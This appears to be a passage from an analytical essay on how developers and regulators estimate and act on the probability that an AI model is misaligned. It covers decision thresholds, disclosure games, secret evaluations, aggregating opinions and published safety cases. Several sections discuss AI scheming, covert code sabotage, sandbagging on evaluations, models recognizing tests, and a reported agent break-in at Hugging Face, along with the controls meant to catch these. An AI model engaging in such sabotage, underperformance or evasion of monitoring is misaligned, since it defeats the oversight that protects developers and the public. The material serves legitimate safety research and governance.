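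Competition raises the developer's threshold further. Suppose a rival is about to release a similar model, and the developer will lose customers worth 2 if it holds back. Compared with withholding, deploying an aligned model now gains 3, while deploying a misaligned one loses 97, so the threshold is 3/(3 + 97), or 3%. At a credence of 2%, releasing the model has an expected value of −1. The developer will therefore release if it expects the rival to release, since holding back would then be worth −2. It will hold back if it expects the rival to do the same, since holding back would then be worth 0. If the rival is in the same position, both companies would be better off if neither released, but each needs some assurance that the other will hold back. A rule that stops both releases could therefore benefit both companies, even ignoring the harm to the public.

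The developer's threshold can also be too low. Suppose releasing an aligned model brings a benefit of 5, of which the developer receives 1, while releasing a misaligned model causes harm of 99, all of which the developer has to pay for. The developer's threshold is then 1%, while society's is 5/104, or 4.8%. At a credence of 2%, the developer would withhold the model even though releasing it has an expected value to society of almost 3. Making developers pay for all the harm they do therefore leads to the right decisions only if they also receive all the benefit.

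Regulators' incentives also differ from the public's. An official who approves a model that later does harm can expect an inquiry, but patients who would have benefited from a model she blocked will probably never find out. Suppose she feels a tenth of the public's loss and a hundredth of its gain. She will then block a model if her credence that it is misaligned exceeds about 0.005%, a tenth of the public's threshold. At a credence of 0.02%, she will block a model whose release is worth +3 to the public.

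### What a release says about a developer's beliefs

A company that releases a model may have little to lose if it is misaligned, rather than being confident that it is aligned. A developer should deploy when the odds of misalignment multiplied by its loss L are less than its benefit B. If B is 1, a developer is indifferent with a credence of 0.1% and a loss of 999, a credence of 1% and a loss of 99, or a credence of 10% and a loss of 9. An outsider who sees only that a company is hesitating can't tell which of these cases applies.

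Watching more decisions may not reveal the probability behind them. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), examined what happens to theorems like Savage's if the value of a consequence can depend on the state in which it occurs. The same preferences then fit many probabilities, each paired with its own scale of values. For example, halving the odds of misalignment and doubling the value of everything at stake if the model is misaligned leaves every choice unchanged. Savage's theorem picks out a single probability only because he assumed by convention that a consequence is worth the same in every state.

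Schervish and colleagues illustrated the problem with currencies. In a simplified version, a dollar will be worth either 100 or 200 yen next year, and a trader is equally willing to bet on either rate for a prize of one dollar. An observer concludes that she thinks the rates equally likely. But a prize of 100 yen is worth a dollar at the first rate and only 50 cents at the second, so for prizes in yen she will pay twice as much to bet on the first. A second observer, who sees only the bets in yen, concludes that she thinks the first rate twice as likely. Which observer is right depends on whether dollars or yen have a constant value to her, and nobody can tell that from her bets.

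A regulator who wants to infer a developer's credence that a model is misaligned from the developer's behaviour needs independent information, such as insurance contracts, about what the developer stands to lose. The regulator could also ask the developer for its credence, but a developer that wants permission to release the model has a reason to give a low figure.

### When sharing information should lead to agreement

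If developers and regulators were honest and ideally rational, exchanging opinions might be enough to end their disagreement. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two people have a common prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. A common prior is a set of probabilities that both held before either had any private information, like the known odds in Harsanyi's lottery. A probability is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that they both know it, and so on.

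*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) gives an example of how much people can learn from each other's probabilities. Two people each draw a ball from an urn, see its colour and put it back without showing it to the other. Both know that 5% of the balls are white and the rest are black. An observer then asks each of them how probable it is that the two of them drew an even number of white balls in total, counting zero as even. Suppose both answer "5%". Someone who had drawn a black ball would have said 95%, since the other ball was probably black too. So both must have drawn white balls, and the observer can be certain that the total is even. Once the two hear each other's answers, they will be certain as well.

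An average of the two answers would have been 5%. Something similar can happen in a release review. Suppose a developer and a regulator both start at 2%, and each finds a warning sign that is five times as likely if the model is misaligned as if it isn't. Each now reports 9.3%. If the two signs are independent, together they multiply the odds by 25, which raises the probability to 34%. If both saw the same sign, the probability is still 9.3%. A minister who receives only the two percentages can't tell whether the probability should be 9.3% or 34%.

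The conditions of Aumann's theorem rarely hold. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) notes that the assumption of identical priors is especially doubtful, and that it can be hard to make everyone's honest estimates common knowledge. Both difficulties apply to AI models. Reviewers start from different views about how training shapes a model's aims, and they have no known odds, as they would in a lottery, to settle which view is right. The developer may keep its evidence secret for commercial reasons, and the regulator knows that the developer gains from a low estimate. In the 2023 forecasting project, eight weeks of discussion barely narrowed disagreement about AI catastrophe, even though the participants had no product to sell.

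### Reports that nobody can check

Suppose a developer knows much more about its model than the regulator does, and the regulator would accept the developer's credence that the model is misaligned if it could be sure what that credence was. Before the developer reports anything, the regulator knows only that this credence is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2%. The developer can report that the model is safe or that it is not, and nobody can check the report.

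If the regulator approved every model reported as safe, the developer would report "safe" whenever its credence was below its own threshold of 1%. The regulator could then infer only that the credence was between 0 and 1%, with an average of 0.5%. That average is above the public's threshold of 0.05%, so the regulator should refuse, and the report makes no difference. The report would make a difference if the two parties' interests were closer. If the public's threshold were 0.6%, the regulator should approve a model reported as safe, although it would sometimes approve one it would have rejected had it known the developer's exact credence.

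Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this kind of communication in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their best-known example, one party knows a number between 0 and 1 and the other chooses an action. If the number is the risk from a model and the action is how strict a regulator's conditions are, the regulator wants the strictness to match the risk, while the developer wants it to be a fixed amount lower.

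If that amount is 0.1, the developer can credibly say only whether the risk is above or below 0.7. The regulator sets the strictness at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.35 if the developer says "below" and 0.85 if it says "above". At a risk of exactly 0.7, the developer would like a strictness of 0.6, halfway between the two, so it is indifferent between the reports. It prefers to say "below" at any lower risk and "above" at any higher risk. More precise reports would not be credible, because a developer whose risk was 0.5 would claim 0.4. If the developer wanted the strictness to be only 0.05 lower, it could credibly distinguish three levels of risk. Once the difference reaches 0.25, the regulator can learn nothing from the developer's reports.

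### Evidence that a developer can prove

Developers can support their claims by handing over transcripts and test records or by letting inspectors repeat a test. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if a seller can prove a product's quality, and can stay silent but not lie, buyers may learn everything the seller knows about that quality.

Suppose a developer's records would justify a credence of 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.6%, 0.8% or 1% that its model is misaligned, and the regulator considers these equally likely. If developers never showed their records, the regulator would assign every model the average, 0.6%. A developer at 0.2% or 0.4% would therefore show its records to lower that estimate. The regulator would then assign 0.8%, the average of the remaining three cases, to any developer that stayed silent, so a developer at 0.6% would show its records too. The average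 for silent developers would then rise to 0.9%, and a developer at 0.8% would do the same. Only a developer at 1% would stay silent, so the regulator could infer 1% from silence.

This reasoning requires the regulator to know that the records exist. Suppose half of all developers have not run the relevant tests. A developer with records that justify a risk estimate of 0.8% or 1% can then stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. The regulator would estimate the average risk from a silent developer at about 0.69%, so a developer at 0.8% would prefer silence and one at 0.6% would prefer to disclose. A developer that expects bad results also has a reason not to run the tests. A duty to run specified tests and report every result would prevent both kinds of avoidance. It would also stop a developer from reporting only the last of many attempts, a selection problem that can make a pass nearly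 worthless as evidence. But even full disclosure would not settle a disagreement about how often a misaligned model would pass the tests.

### Tests that the developer cannot predict

A regulator may not know which tests to ask for. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, studies an evaluator who knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, and a developer who may know more. The paper uses "misalignment" to mean a gap between the developer's incentives and society's interests, not a model with bad dispositions.

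Suppose three tasks matter equally: writing secure code, giving sound medical advice and refusing to help with fraud. The evaluator has tests for only the first two. If it publishes them, the developer gains nothing by working on fraud refusal. Truong and colleagues prove that for every fixed, published set of tests that leaves something out, there are possible missing tasks for which the developer's best response to the tests is a model that is worse for society than another it could have built.

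They then let the evaluator keep its tests secret and score the model on one drawn at random. The developer's best response is to maximize its average score over the tasks it thinks might come up. If it believes the evaluator is equally likely to test any of the three tasks, it will work on all three, including the one for which the evaluator has no test. The evaluator gains because the developer overestimates how well informed the evaluator is.

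The theorem limits how much society can lose when the developer's beliefs are off:

loss to society ≤ 4 × *D* × *TV*.

Here *D* is the largest difference in score that any two models could have on a single task. *TV*, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the weight society gives to any group of tasks and the probability the developer assigns to being tested on that group. In the example *TV* is zero, so society loses nothing. If the developer learned that the evaluator had no test for fraud, *TV* would be one-third and the limit would be 1.33*D*. The theorem would then guarantee nothing, because the loss can never exceed *D* anyway.

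A score from a single random task is very noisy. Scoring each model on *k* tasks divides the variance by about *k*, but the developer then learns more quickly which tasks the evaluator has. In the repeated version of the game, the upper bound on society's loss after *m* revealed tasks is proportional to *m*/(*m* + *N*), where *N* is the number of tasks that exist. If *N* is 400, revealing 100 tasks raises the bound to a fifth of its maximum, whether the evaluator reveals them ten at a time or one at a time.

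The evaluator can make up for these leaks by looking for gaps in its task set, for example through user complaints and incident reports, and adding tasks to fill them. Truong and colleagues simulated this for 200 rounds, using tasks derived from the results of 48 AI systems on a public benchmark. Their evaluator could at first test only four of eight skills. Society's loss rose and then fell when the evaluator corrected the set by adding tasks, but otherwise kept growing, and grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks in each round. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and corrected the set slowly, which they say is how many benchmarks work by default.

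These are good reasons for a regulator to keep some of its tests private and to keep changing them. They apply when a developer trains for the test and this training really improves the model on the tasks tested. Private, changing tests do not help with a model that recognizes any test, even a private one, and behaves differently in use. Secrecy also makes it harder for the public to check the regulator's work, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge, so it weakens the reasons a regulator can give to a company whose model it rejects.

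### Ten laboratories and one dangerous step

When several laboratories can each take the same step, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous kind of model, the step happens if any one of them goes ahead. Suppose ten laboratories all want what is best for the world, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the step safe. The chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

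Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model, each party's estimate of the value of an initiative is its true value plus a random error, and each party acts if its estimate is positive. The errors are as likely to be too low as too high, and nobody is selfish. But the initiative goes ahead whenever the highest estimate is positive, and the highest estimate tends to be further above the true value the more parties there are. If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, a single party has a 16% chance of acting, but with five parties the chance that at least one acts is 58%. They give the example of the grazier Thomas Austin, who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859, when many other people could have done the same but had held back.

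The 65% figure depends on the laboratories erring independently. If they all rely on the same test, which misleads either all of them or none, the chance that at least one goes ahead falls to 10%.

Vetoes have the opposite effect. If a developer needed permission from ten regulators, each with an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, at least one would block a safe model 65% of the time.

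Bostrom and colleagues propose that anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone, and they describe several ways to do it. The laboratories could pool their data and reasoning, although this takes time, may spread dangerous information and may not resolve their disagreement. They could also let one party decide. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would bring the chance of a mistake in the example back down to 10%. A majority vote would lower it to about 0.015% if the laboratories' errors are independent, because at least six of the ten would have to be wrong.

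A laboratory that can't communicate with the others can still estimate the danger on the assumption that its decision matters. Suppose the step had an even chance of being dangerous before anyone assessed it, and each laboratory judges correctly 90% of the time. A laboratory that judges the step safe should put the probability of danger at 10%. But if the others act on their own judgement, its decision makes a difference only when all nine have judged the step dangerous. In that case the odds are about 43 million to 1 that the step is dangerous, so the laboratory should hold back.

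If every laboratory reasoned like this, none would take even a safe step, and others could no longer infer what a laboratory thought from its restraint. Bostrom and colleagues therefore calculate a level of caution that all the parties can adopt together. When true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, each of two parties should act only if its own estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is above 1. Real decisions rarely come with such clear numbers, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people could usually do the calculation.

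If only the laboratories able to take a step vote on it, the vote excludes those that never developed the ability because they thought the step was a bad idea. This biases the result towards going ahead. The vote also excludes the people the step would affect. Bostrom and colleagues discuss both problems but do not resolve them.

Another, more general objection to their proposal is that much of human progress came from people who acted against the majority view. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who devised the bets on coloured balls and leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that other pressures to conform may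 have made people too cautious in the past. The historical record is also a poor guide to steps that could do far more harm than any earlier success did good, but the objection is strong for smaller, reversible steps.

### Combining several people's probabilities

A government might try to avoid these problems by combining everyone's opinions into a single probability and a single estimate of the loss. The obvious method is averaging, but this can lead to a decision that everyone opposes. Suppose Anna and Ben are advising on whether to release a model, and both value the release at 1 if the model is aligned. Anna thinks misalignment is very unlikely but would be a disaster, while Ben thinks it is quite likely but would do little harm.

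| | Credence in misalignment | Loss if misaligned | Expected value of deploying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.1% | 500 | 0.999 − 0.5 = +0.499 |
| Ben | 30% | 2 | 0.7 − 0.6 = +0.1 |
| Average credence and loss | 15.05% | 251 | 0.85 − 37.78 = about −37 |

Anna and Ben both favour deployment, Anna because she thinks misalignment is less likely than Ben does, and Ben because he expects it to do less harm than Anna does. Their agreement is a false consensus, since each rejects the other's reason. Averaging their probabilities and their estimates of the harm gives a result strongly against deployment. Either of them would value deployment at −149 if they combined Ben's probability with Anna's estimate of the harm.

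Such cases can also arise with methods other than averaging. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, studied methods that form a group's probabilities only from its members' probabilities, and its values only from their values. They required the group to adopt any probability that all its members share, and never to choose an option when every member prefers the same alternative. They proved that only dictatorial methods meet these conditions, meaning that the group's probabilities are always those of one particular member.

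Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar result within Savage's theory. He assumed that a group and all its members satisfy Savage's conditions, and that the group prefers one act to another whenever every member does. If the members' probabilities and values differ enough, the group must take its probabilities or its values from a single member. A slightly stronger condition requires the group to prefer one act to another whenever at least one member does and no member has the opposite preference. Generally, no method of combining the members' views satisfies this along with Savage's conditions.

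To resolve this conflict, many writers would give up the rule that unanimous preferences always bind the group. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, dying at −5 and calling it off at 0, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Both prefer to fight, but only because at least one of them is badly mistaken about his chances. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that the men's agreement is no reason for society to approve of the duel, though they don't claim this proves that it should not take place.

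Mongin makes the same point about reasons. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. One group hopes the bridge will end the country's traditional way of life, and the other is confident that it won't. An official who wants to act on the people's reasons can't base her decision on their shared preference, because the reasons behind it conflict.

Gilboa and colleagues therefore require society to follow a unanimous judgement only when everyone agrees on the probabilities involved. They prove that a society meets this weaker rule if and only if its probabilities are a weighted combination of its members' probabilities and its values are a weighted combination of their values. Anna and Ben assign different probabilities, so the rule does not require an official to follow their agreement, and the official can accept the result of −37.

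A different official could instead average Anna's and Ben's expected values, which gives +0.3 and is consistent with their agreement. At the average credence of 15.05%, this is equivalent to setting the loss at about 3.7. Anna's estimate of 500 has little effect because she thinks the loss is so unlikely. The method avoids the impossibility results only by letting the group's values depend on its members' beliefs, which Hylland and Zeckhauser ruled out.

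Even someone who keeps beliefs and values separate must choose how to average the beliefs. Suppose Anna and Ben see a test result that is ten times as probable if the model is aligned. If each updates first, their average credence falls to 2.06%. If an official updates the original average instead, it falls to 1.74%. The result of ordinary averaging therefore depends on whether the group averages before or after updating on the evidence. The geometric mean of the odds gives 2.03% before the test and 0.21% afterwards, whether the official averages or updates first.

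Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, proves that a group that maximizes expected utility, updates by Bayes' rule and meets some mild conditions must combine its members' beliefs geometrically and their values by ordinary weighted averaging. For Anna and Ben before the test, with equal weights, this puts the value of deploying at about −4, and the official would still withhold the model. But if the official applied a 5% threshold to the credence alone, the ordinary average would be three times the limit and the geometric average well below it.

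Mongin's urn example shows how both methods can fail. Two people each gave a probability of 5%, so every kind of average was 5%, but the right answer was 100%. Averages are most suitable when people have seen the same evidence and interpreted it differently. When they have seen different evidence, an official should try to collect the evidence itself.

A statement that society puts the probability of misalignment at 15% therefore depends on more than what people believe. Someone has decided whose opinions to include, how much weight to give each, and whether to average the probabilities or the odds, and no fact about the model settles those choices. Anna and Ben could each fairly say that 15% is not their own probability. A regulator with the authority to decide can adopt 15% as its own credence, but it then has to defend both that figure and the loss it used.

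## How developers and regulators state and use these estimates

A regulator that adopts a probability as its own has to defend it, and so does a developer that wants to release a model. Companies in safety-critical industries have long done this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The people writing a safety case split one top claim into smaller claims that together imply it, and keep splitting until a test, a record or an expert's judgement can support each of the smallest claims. They call a reason to doubt any step a "defeater".

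### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 40,000

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The safety case's top claim is that the probability of the agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is less than 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products the agent helps make.

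| Source of harm | Highest probability allowed |
|---|---|
| All sources | 1 in 10,000 |
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| No human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| – of which the agent's mistakes | 1 in 40,000 |
| – of which scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 |

Scheming here means intentionally and covertly pursuing an objective that conflicts with the company's intentions. The team developed only the part of the argument about scheming and left malice and mistakes to other safety cases.

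Adding the limits in this way is valid even if the branches overlap, because the probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. However, the sum leaves out any harm that belongs to no branch. When the team compared their case with British guidance on insider threats, they noticed that they had not considered whether the agent might manipulate employees.

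The draft also double-counts its risk allowance of 1 in 40,000 for scheming, which has to cover both sabotage of the robots' code and attacks on the company's own systems. The team allotted all of it to sabotage and gave no figure for the attacks, though they note that they have yet to settle the division.

They list the lack of a derivation for the 1 in 10,000 target as an open defeater. The threshold formula shows what a derivation would involve. If the agent is worth $100,000 to RobotCorp over the three months and the only possible harm is a loss of $10 million, the company should accept a probability of harm of up to about 1%, a hundred times the target. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 would imply a loss of about $1 billion. RobotCorp might reach that figure by placing a high value on the lives of people who work near its robots, but it would have to state that value explicitly.

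The equal split between mistakes and scheming also needs a reason. Allowing 1 in 25,000 for mistakes and 1 in 100,000 for scheming would give the same total, and would suit a company that found scheming cheaper to prevent than mistakes.

### What could support 1 in 40,000

RobotCorp could not establish this limit from experience. To be 95% confident that the probability of harm from scheming is below 1 in 40,000, it would need about 120,000 independent three-month deployments without such harm. The results would also take years, because a hidden flaw might injure someone at any time in a robot's life.

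The company could instead multiply several larger probabilities:

P(harm from scheming) = *s* × *m* × *r*.

Here *s* is the probability that the agent attempts serious sabotage, *m* is the probability that the company's checks on the code miss it, and *r* is the probability that the robot's physical safety limits then fail to prevent the harm.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues assume that the agent is misaligned and rely mainly on the controls around it. The most cautious version of this assumption sets *s* to 1 in the formula. If *m* and *r* are each 1 in 200, the product of the three is 1 in 40,000. RobotCorp could estimate *m* by planting harmful changes in its code and counting how many of them its checks catch. If the checks caught all 600 of 600 planted changes, the company could be 95% confident that *m* was below 1 in 200.

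Suppose RobotCorp accepts a reviewer's credence of 2% that the agent would attempt sabotage. With *s* at 0.02, *m* could be as high as 1 in 40 and *r* as high as 1 in 20, and the company would need to catch only about 120 planted changes without a miss. It would be skipping 480 tests and accepting weaker physical limits because of the reviewer's opinion, which is the hardest of the three numbers to check. The company can avoid this by assuming that the agent will attempt sabotage, while still treating the other two factors as ordinary probabilities.

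Repeated attempts make sabotage more likely to get past the controls. If the checks had an independent 1 in 200 chance of missing each attempt, an agent that tried 100 times would have a 39% chance of getting at least one through. If the company suspended the agent as soon as it caught anything, the chance would fall to 1 in 200, because sabotage could succeed only if the checks missed the first attempt. The safety case therefore includes a plan to suspend the agent and quarantine its code. The team point out that the plan has a weakness, because sabotaged code can be approved and sit in a product before anyone discovers it.

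The planted changes also have to resemble what a scheming agent would do. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues specify an adversary who codes at least as well as the company's best reviewer, knows the whole review process and can spread one attack over many changes. RobotCorp has to find people or systems that can play this adversary. It must also keep the agent away from the tools that check the agent's work, since tools it helped to write might all miss the same things.

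The team had not gathered any evidence for these checks, so they concluded that the case could not yet support deployment. They instead considered whether RobotCorp should pay for the controls and tests. A Bayesian would describe this as paying for information before deciding whether to deploy.

### Confidence in a claim that contains a probability

A safety case can contain two probabilities, one for the risk of harm and one for confidence in the argument about that risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares them with a weather forecast. If a forecaster's predictions of a sunny day have been right 19 times out of 20, the forecast is 95% reliable. Even if the forecast were itself a probability, such as a 70% chance of sun, the 95% would still describe its reliability. Likewise, a developer can be 95% confident in an argument that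 the risk of harm is below 1 in 40,000.

A developer can be more confident in a weaker claim about a model's safety. For example, it will be more confident that a model has less than a 1% chance of causing a billion-dollar loss than that the model poses no risk. A manager who sees only the confidence figure could therefore prefer the weaker claim by mistake.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues calculated how confidence in the parts of an argument combines into confidence in the whole. Their example was a fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse, with seven parts that all had to hold. For 95% confidence in the fragment, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each part. They calculated this both by multiplying the seven figures (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95), which assumes that the parts are independent, and by adding up the doubts (7 × 0.7% ≈ 5%), which does not. An argument with 70 such parts would need about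 99.93% confidence in each.

The requirement is less severe when separate arguments support the same claim. If a developer is 80% confident in each of two arguments, and the two would fail independently, it can be 96% confident that at least one is sound. But two arguments that depend on the same tests could fail together.

Even 95% confidence in the argument is low for a limit as strict as RobotCorp's. If the probability of harm would be 1% when the argument is wrong, the 5% chance that it is wrong contributes a 1 in 2,000 probability of harm, twenty times the limit. Doubt about tests puts the same kind of lower bound on the estimate.

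Barrett, Fox and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, using language models in place of experts, to make confidence figures less dependent on individual opinion. In the Delphi method, panel members give estimates, consider one another's reasoning and revise. An advantage over a private judgement is that others can rerun the procedure and read the reasoning. But a panel that gives consistent answers may still be wrong, and language models often share errors. If the panel were judging whether a model is misaligned, its members might also have the same hidden aims.

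Barrett, Fox and colleagues found it very hard to produce credible numbers, but thought that trying improved the safety case. They also recommend that developers bring in outsiders to look for defeaters, since people who build a system tend to overlook its flaws.

### An outside review of DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind has published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argues that a model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it had both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation. It uses test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

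*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), edited by Stephen Barrett, describes how six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case, with little contact with the company. Each reviewer first read the case alone, to avoid copying the others' opinions. They then checked its logic, listed ways the model could cause harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-arguments. They aimed to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the case authors' natural bias towards their own conclusion.

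The reviewers were unsure exactly what DeepMind was claiming. The company had not defined "severe harm" in the case, so they defined it as a loss above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in one incident. "Internal deployment" might refer to DeepMind or to all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers also could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

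The reviewers then disputed the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a coding error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither failure required anyone to hide anything. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. The CrowdStrike failure does refute the claim that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, but it does not show how often oversight would miss deliberate sabotage.

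The objection matters because of the form of DeepMind's argument. The probability of severe harm from scheming is at most

P(the model has both abilities) + P(it causes harm by a route that does not need both).

The company's tests affect only the first term. If they made a reviewer 99.9% sure that the model lacked at least one of the abilities, and the second term were 1%, the upper limit on the total would still be 1.1%. Repeating the same tests could never bring that limit below 1%.

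The reviewers also doubted how much the tests showed about the first term. They asked whether each result was more likely if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false, the comparison a likelihood ratio measures. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on the abilities tested, but only weakly supported the claim that matters, that the model lacks these abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

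The review omits likelihood ratios because the numbers would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. It also gives no figure for confidence in the top claim, because such a figure is most useful once an argument is sound and its defeaters have been answered, and this argument had not reached that point. A manager with a prior of 2% could not use the review to calculate a new probability, but she would know that these tests did not justify lowering her estimate by much.

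The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing its argument and tests, and said that the gaps reflect the state of the field. They had judged the case by the standard they thought appropriate for supporting a decision to deploy. DeepMind could reasonably reply that a research paper need not meet that standard, unless the company also relied on the paper to deploy the model.

### Stating the assumptions

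Barnett and Thiergart argued that evaluations cannot provide robust evidence of alignment. They have also proposed that regulators require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. A developer might assume that it has thought of every important threat, that its test tasks resemble the real danger, and that its testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. Under the proposal, a developer that could not justify such assumptions would have to stop, even if the model had passed every test.

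This rule would put the burden of proof on the developer. Its effect would depend on what counts as adequate justification. No developer could meet a standard of certainty, and the rule would add only paperwork if developers could justify an assumption by saying it seemed reasonable. A regulator could set an intermediate standard by asking for a separate test of each assumption, such as counting how many planted flaws the testers found.

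The RobotCorp example shows why customers need this information too. The team first tried to reuse DeepMind's safety case, but DeepMind had assumed that it would oversee the model itself, and customers do not receive that oversight with the model. The reviewers also understood DeepMind to be trying to rule out a harm about a hundred times larger than RobotCorp's limit of $10 million. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that developers supply each model with a list of the conditions under which its safety claims hold, as makers of safety-critical components do in other industries.

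They also doubt that arguments from inability will last. In their view, OpenAI's agents showed stealth and situational awareness when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026. Developers of the most capable models will probably have to argue instead that their controls work or that the model is aligned. The team knows of no safety case that argues a model is aligned.

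### Ratings in words

Anthropic publishes its overall judgements in words. It called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", and the overall risk for Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". Readers can tell from these phrases that the risk rose, but not whether it rose by 10% or tenfold.

Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 partly by comparing the model with Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had already rated "very low". According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, released in July, the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties. Comparing models saves work, but any mistake in the rating of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5. Small doubts about each comparison also add up. If a company is 99% confident that each new model is no riskier than the one before,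 after ten releases its confidence that the latest is no riskier than the first could be as low as 90%.

In August, Anthropic raised its broad estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same rating in September. Axios also reported that the company did not plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, but was not slowing AI development generally.

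A company that raises its estimate after bad news is using it as a credence, as the Bayesian view recommends. But if the estimate rises from "very low" to "low", a manager cannot tell from those words whether to change her decision about releasing a model. If "very low" meant 0.5% and "low" meant 2%, the risk would have crossed a 1% threshold, and she should withhold a model she would previously have released. If they meant 0.01% and 0.05%, she should still release it.

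Verbal probabilities are also hard to combine. In its August report, Anthropic assesses how likely each kind of misalignment is, how much harm it would do and how likely the company is to prevent that harm. The company thinks that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour very widely is very unlikely to exist undetected, but that if it did exist, the company would be only somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. If "very unlikely" means between 0.1% and 1%, and "somewhat likely" means between 70% and 90%, the probability that such misalignment exists undetected and the company fails to prevent a catastrophe is between 0.01% and 0.3%. Two readers who accept the report's wording could therefore differ 30-fold in their estimates and disagree about whether to release the model.

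One argument for using words instead of numbers is that a figure such as 0.05% would seem more precise than the evidence justifies, and readers might repeat it without its qualifications. Anthropic could avoid this by publishing a probability range for each word. Readers could then see more easily whether a change of rating reflected new evidence or a new use of the word.

An estimate also depends on whether the company carries out its own work correctly. Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security during the development of Mythos Preview, and said that this level of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, lists further problems, including a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Such lapses matter even if they did no harm, because a reviewer may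 be concluding that a model is safe on the grounds that nobody saw it misbehave.

### Reviewers outside and inside the company

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has rules for the external review of the company's risk reports, including how it selects reviewers and what access it gives them. METR reviewed the part of the February report about AI systems automating research and development, which is a different danger from misalignment. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about use of the model, but METR thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were not detailed enough, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

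METR criticized the evidence and reasoning behind the conclusion, which can be weak even when the conclusion is true. Outsiders often can't do more than this to assess a subjective probability about one model. They can ask who gave the opinions, what the question was, and whether the evidence supports the inference, without having a better probability of their own.

An evaluator inside the company could do more than DeepMind's reviewers, who saw only a finished paper and spent part of their time reconstructing analyses that the company might already have had. She could see how many versions of a model failed a test and how the company repaired them, which determines how much evidence a final pass provides. She could also object before the company set a release date. Her main disadvantage is that she would depend on the company for access and might come to share its assumptions. Independent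 pay, a right to publish and regular rotation would reduce her dependence more than they would keep her from adopting the company's assumptions.

### Safeguards when a danger cannot be ruled out

OpenAI has often used a precautionary rule instead of an overall estimate. Coulton (*OpenAI*, December 2025) reported that the company was planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk. In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the next level, "critical", according to Reuters (*OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026).

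This resembles the worst-case position, because the company acts on the upper end of what the evidence allows. In CSET's terms, it responds to the Plausibility of a danger rather than to Belief in it. The rule also relies on an unstated threshold, because nobody can rule out a capability with certainty and the company has to decide below what probability it will stop applying the safeguards.

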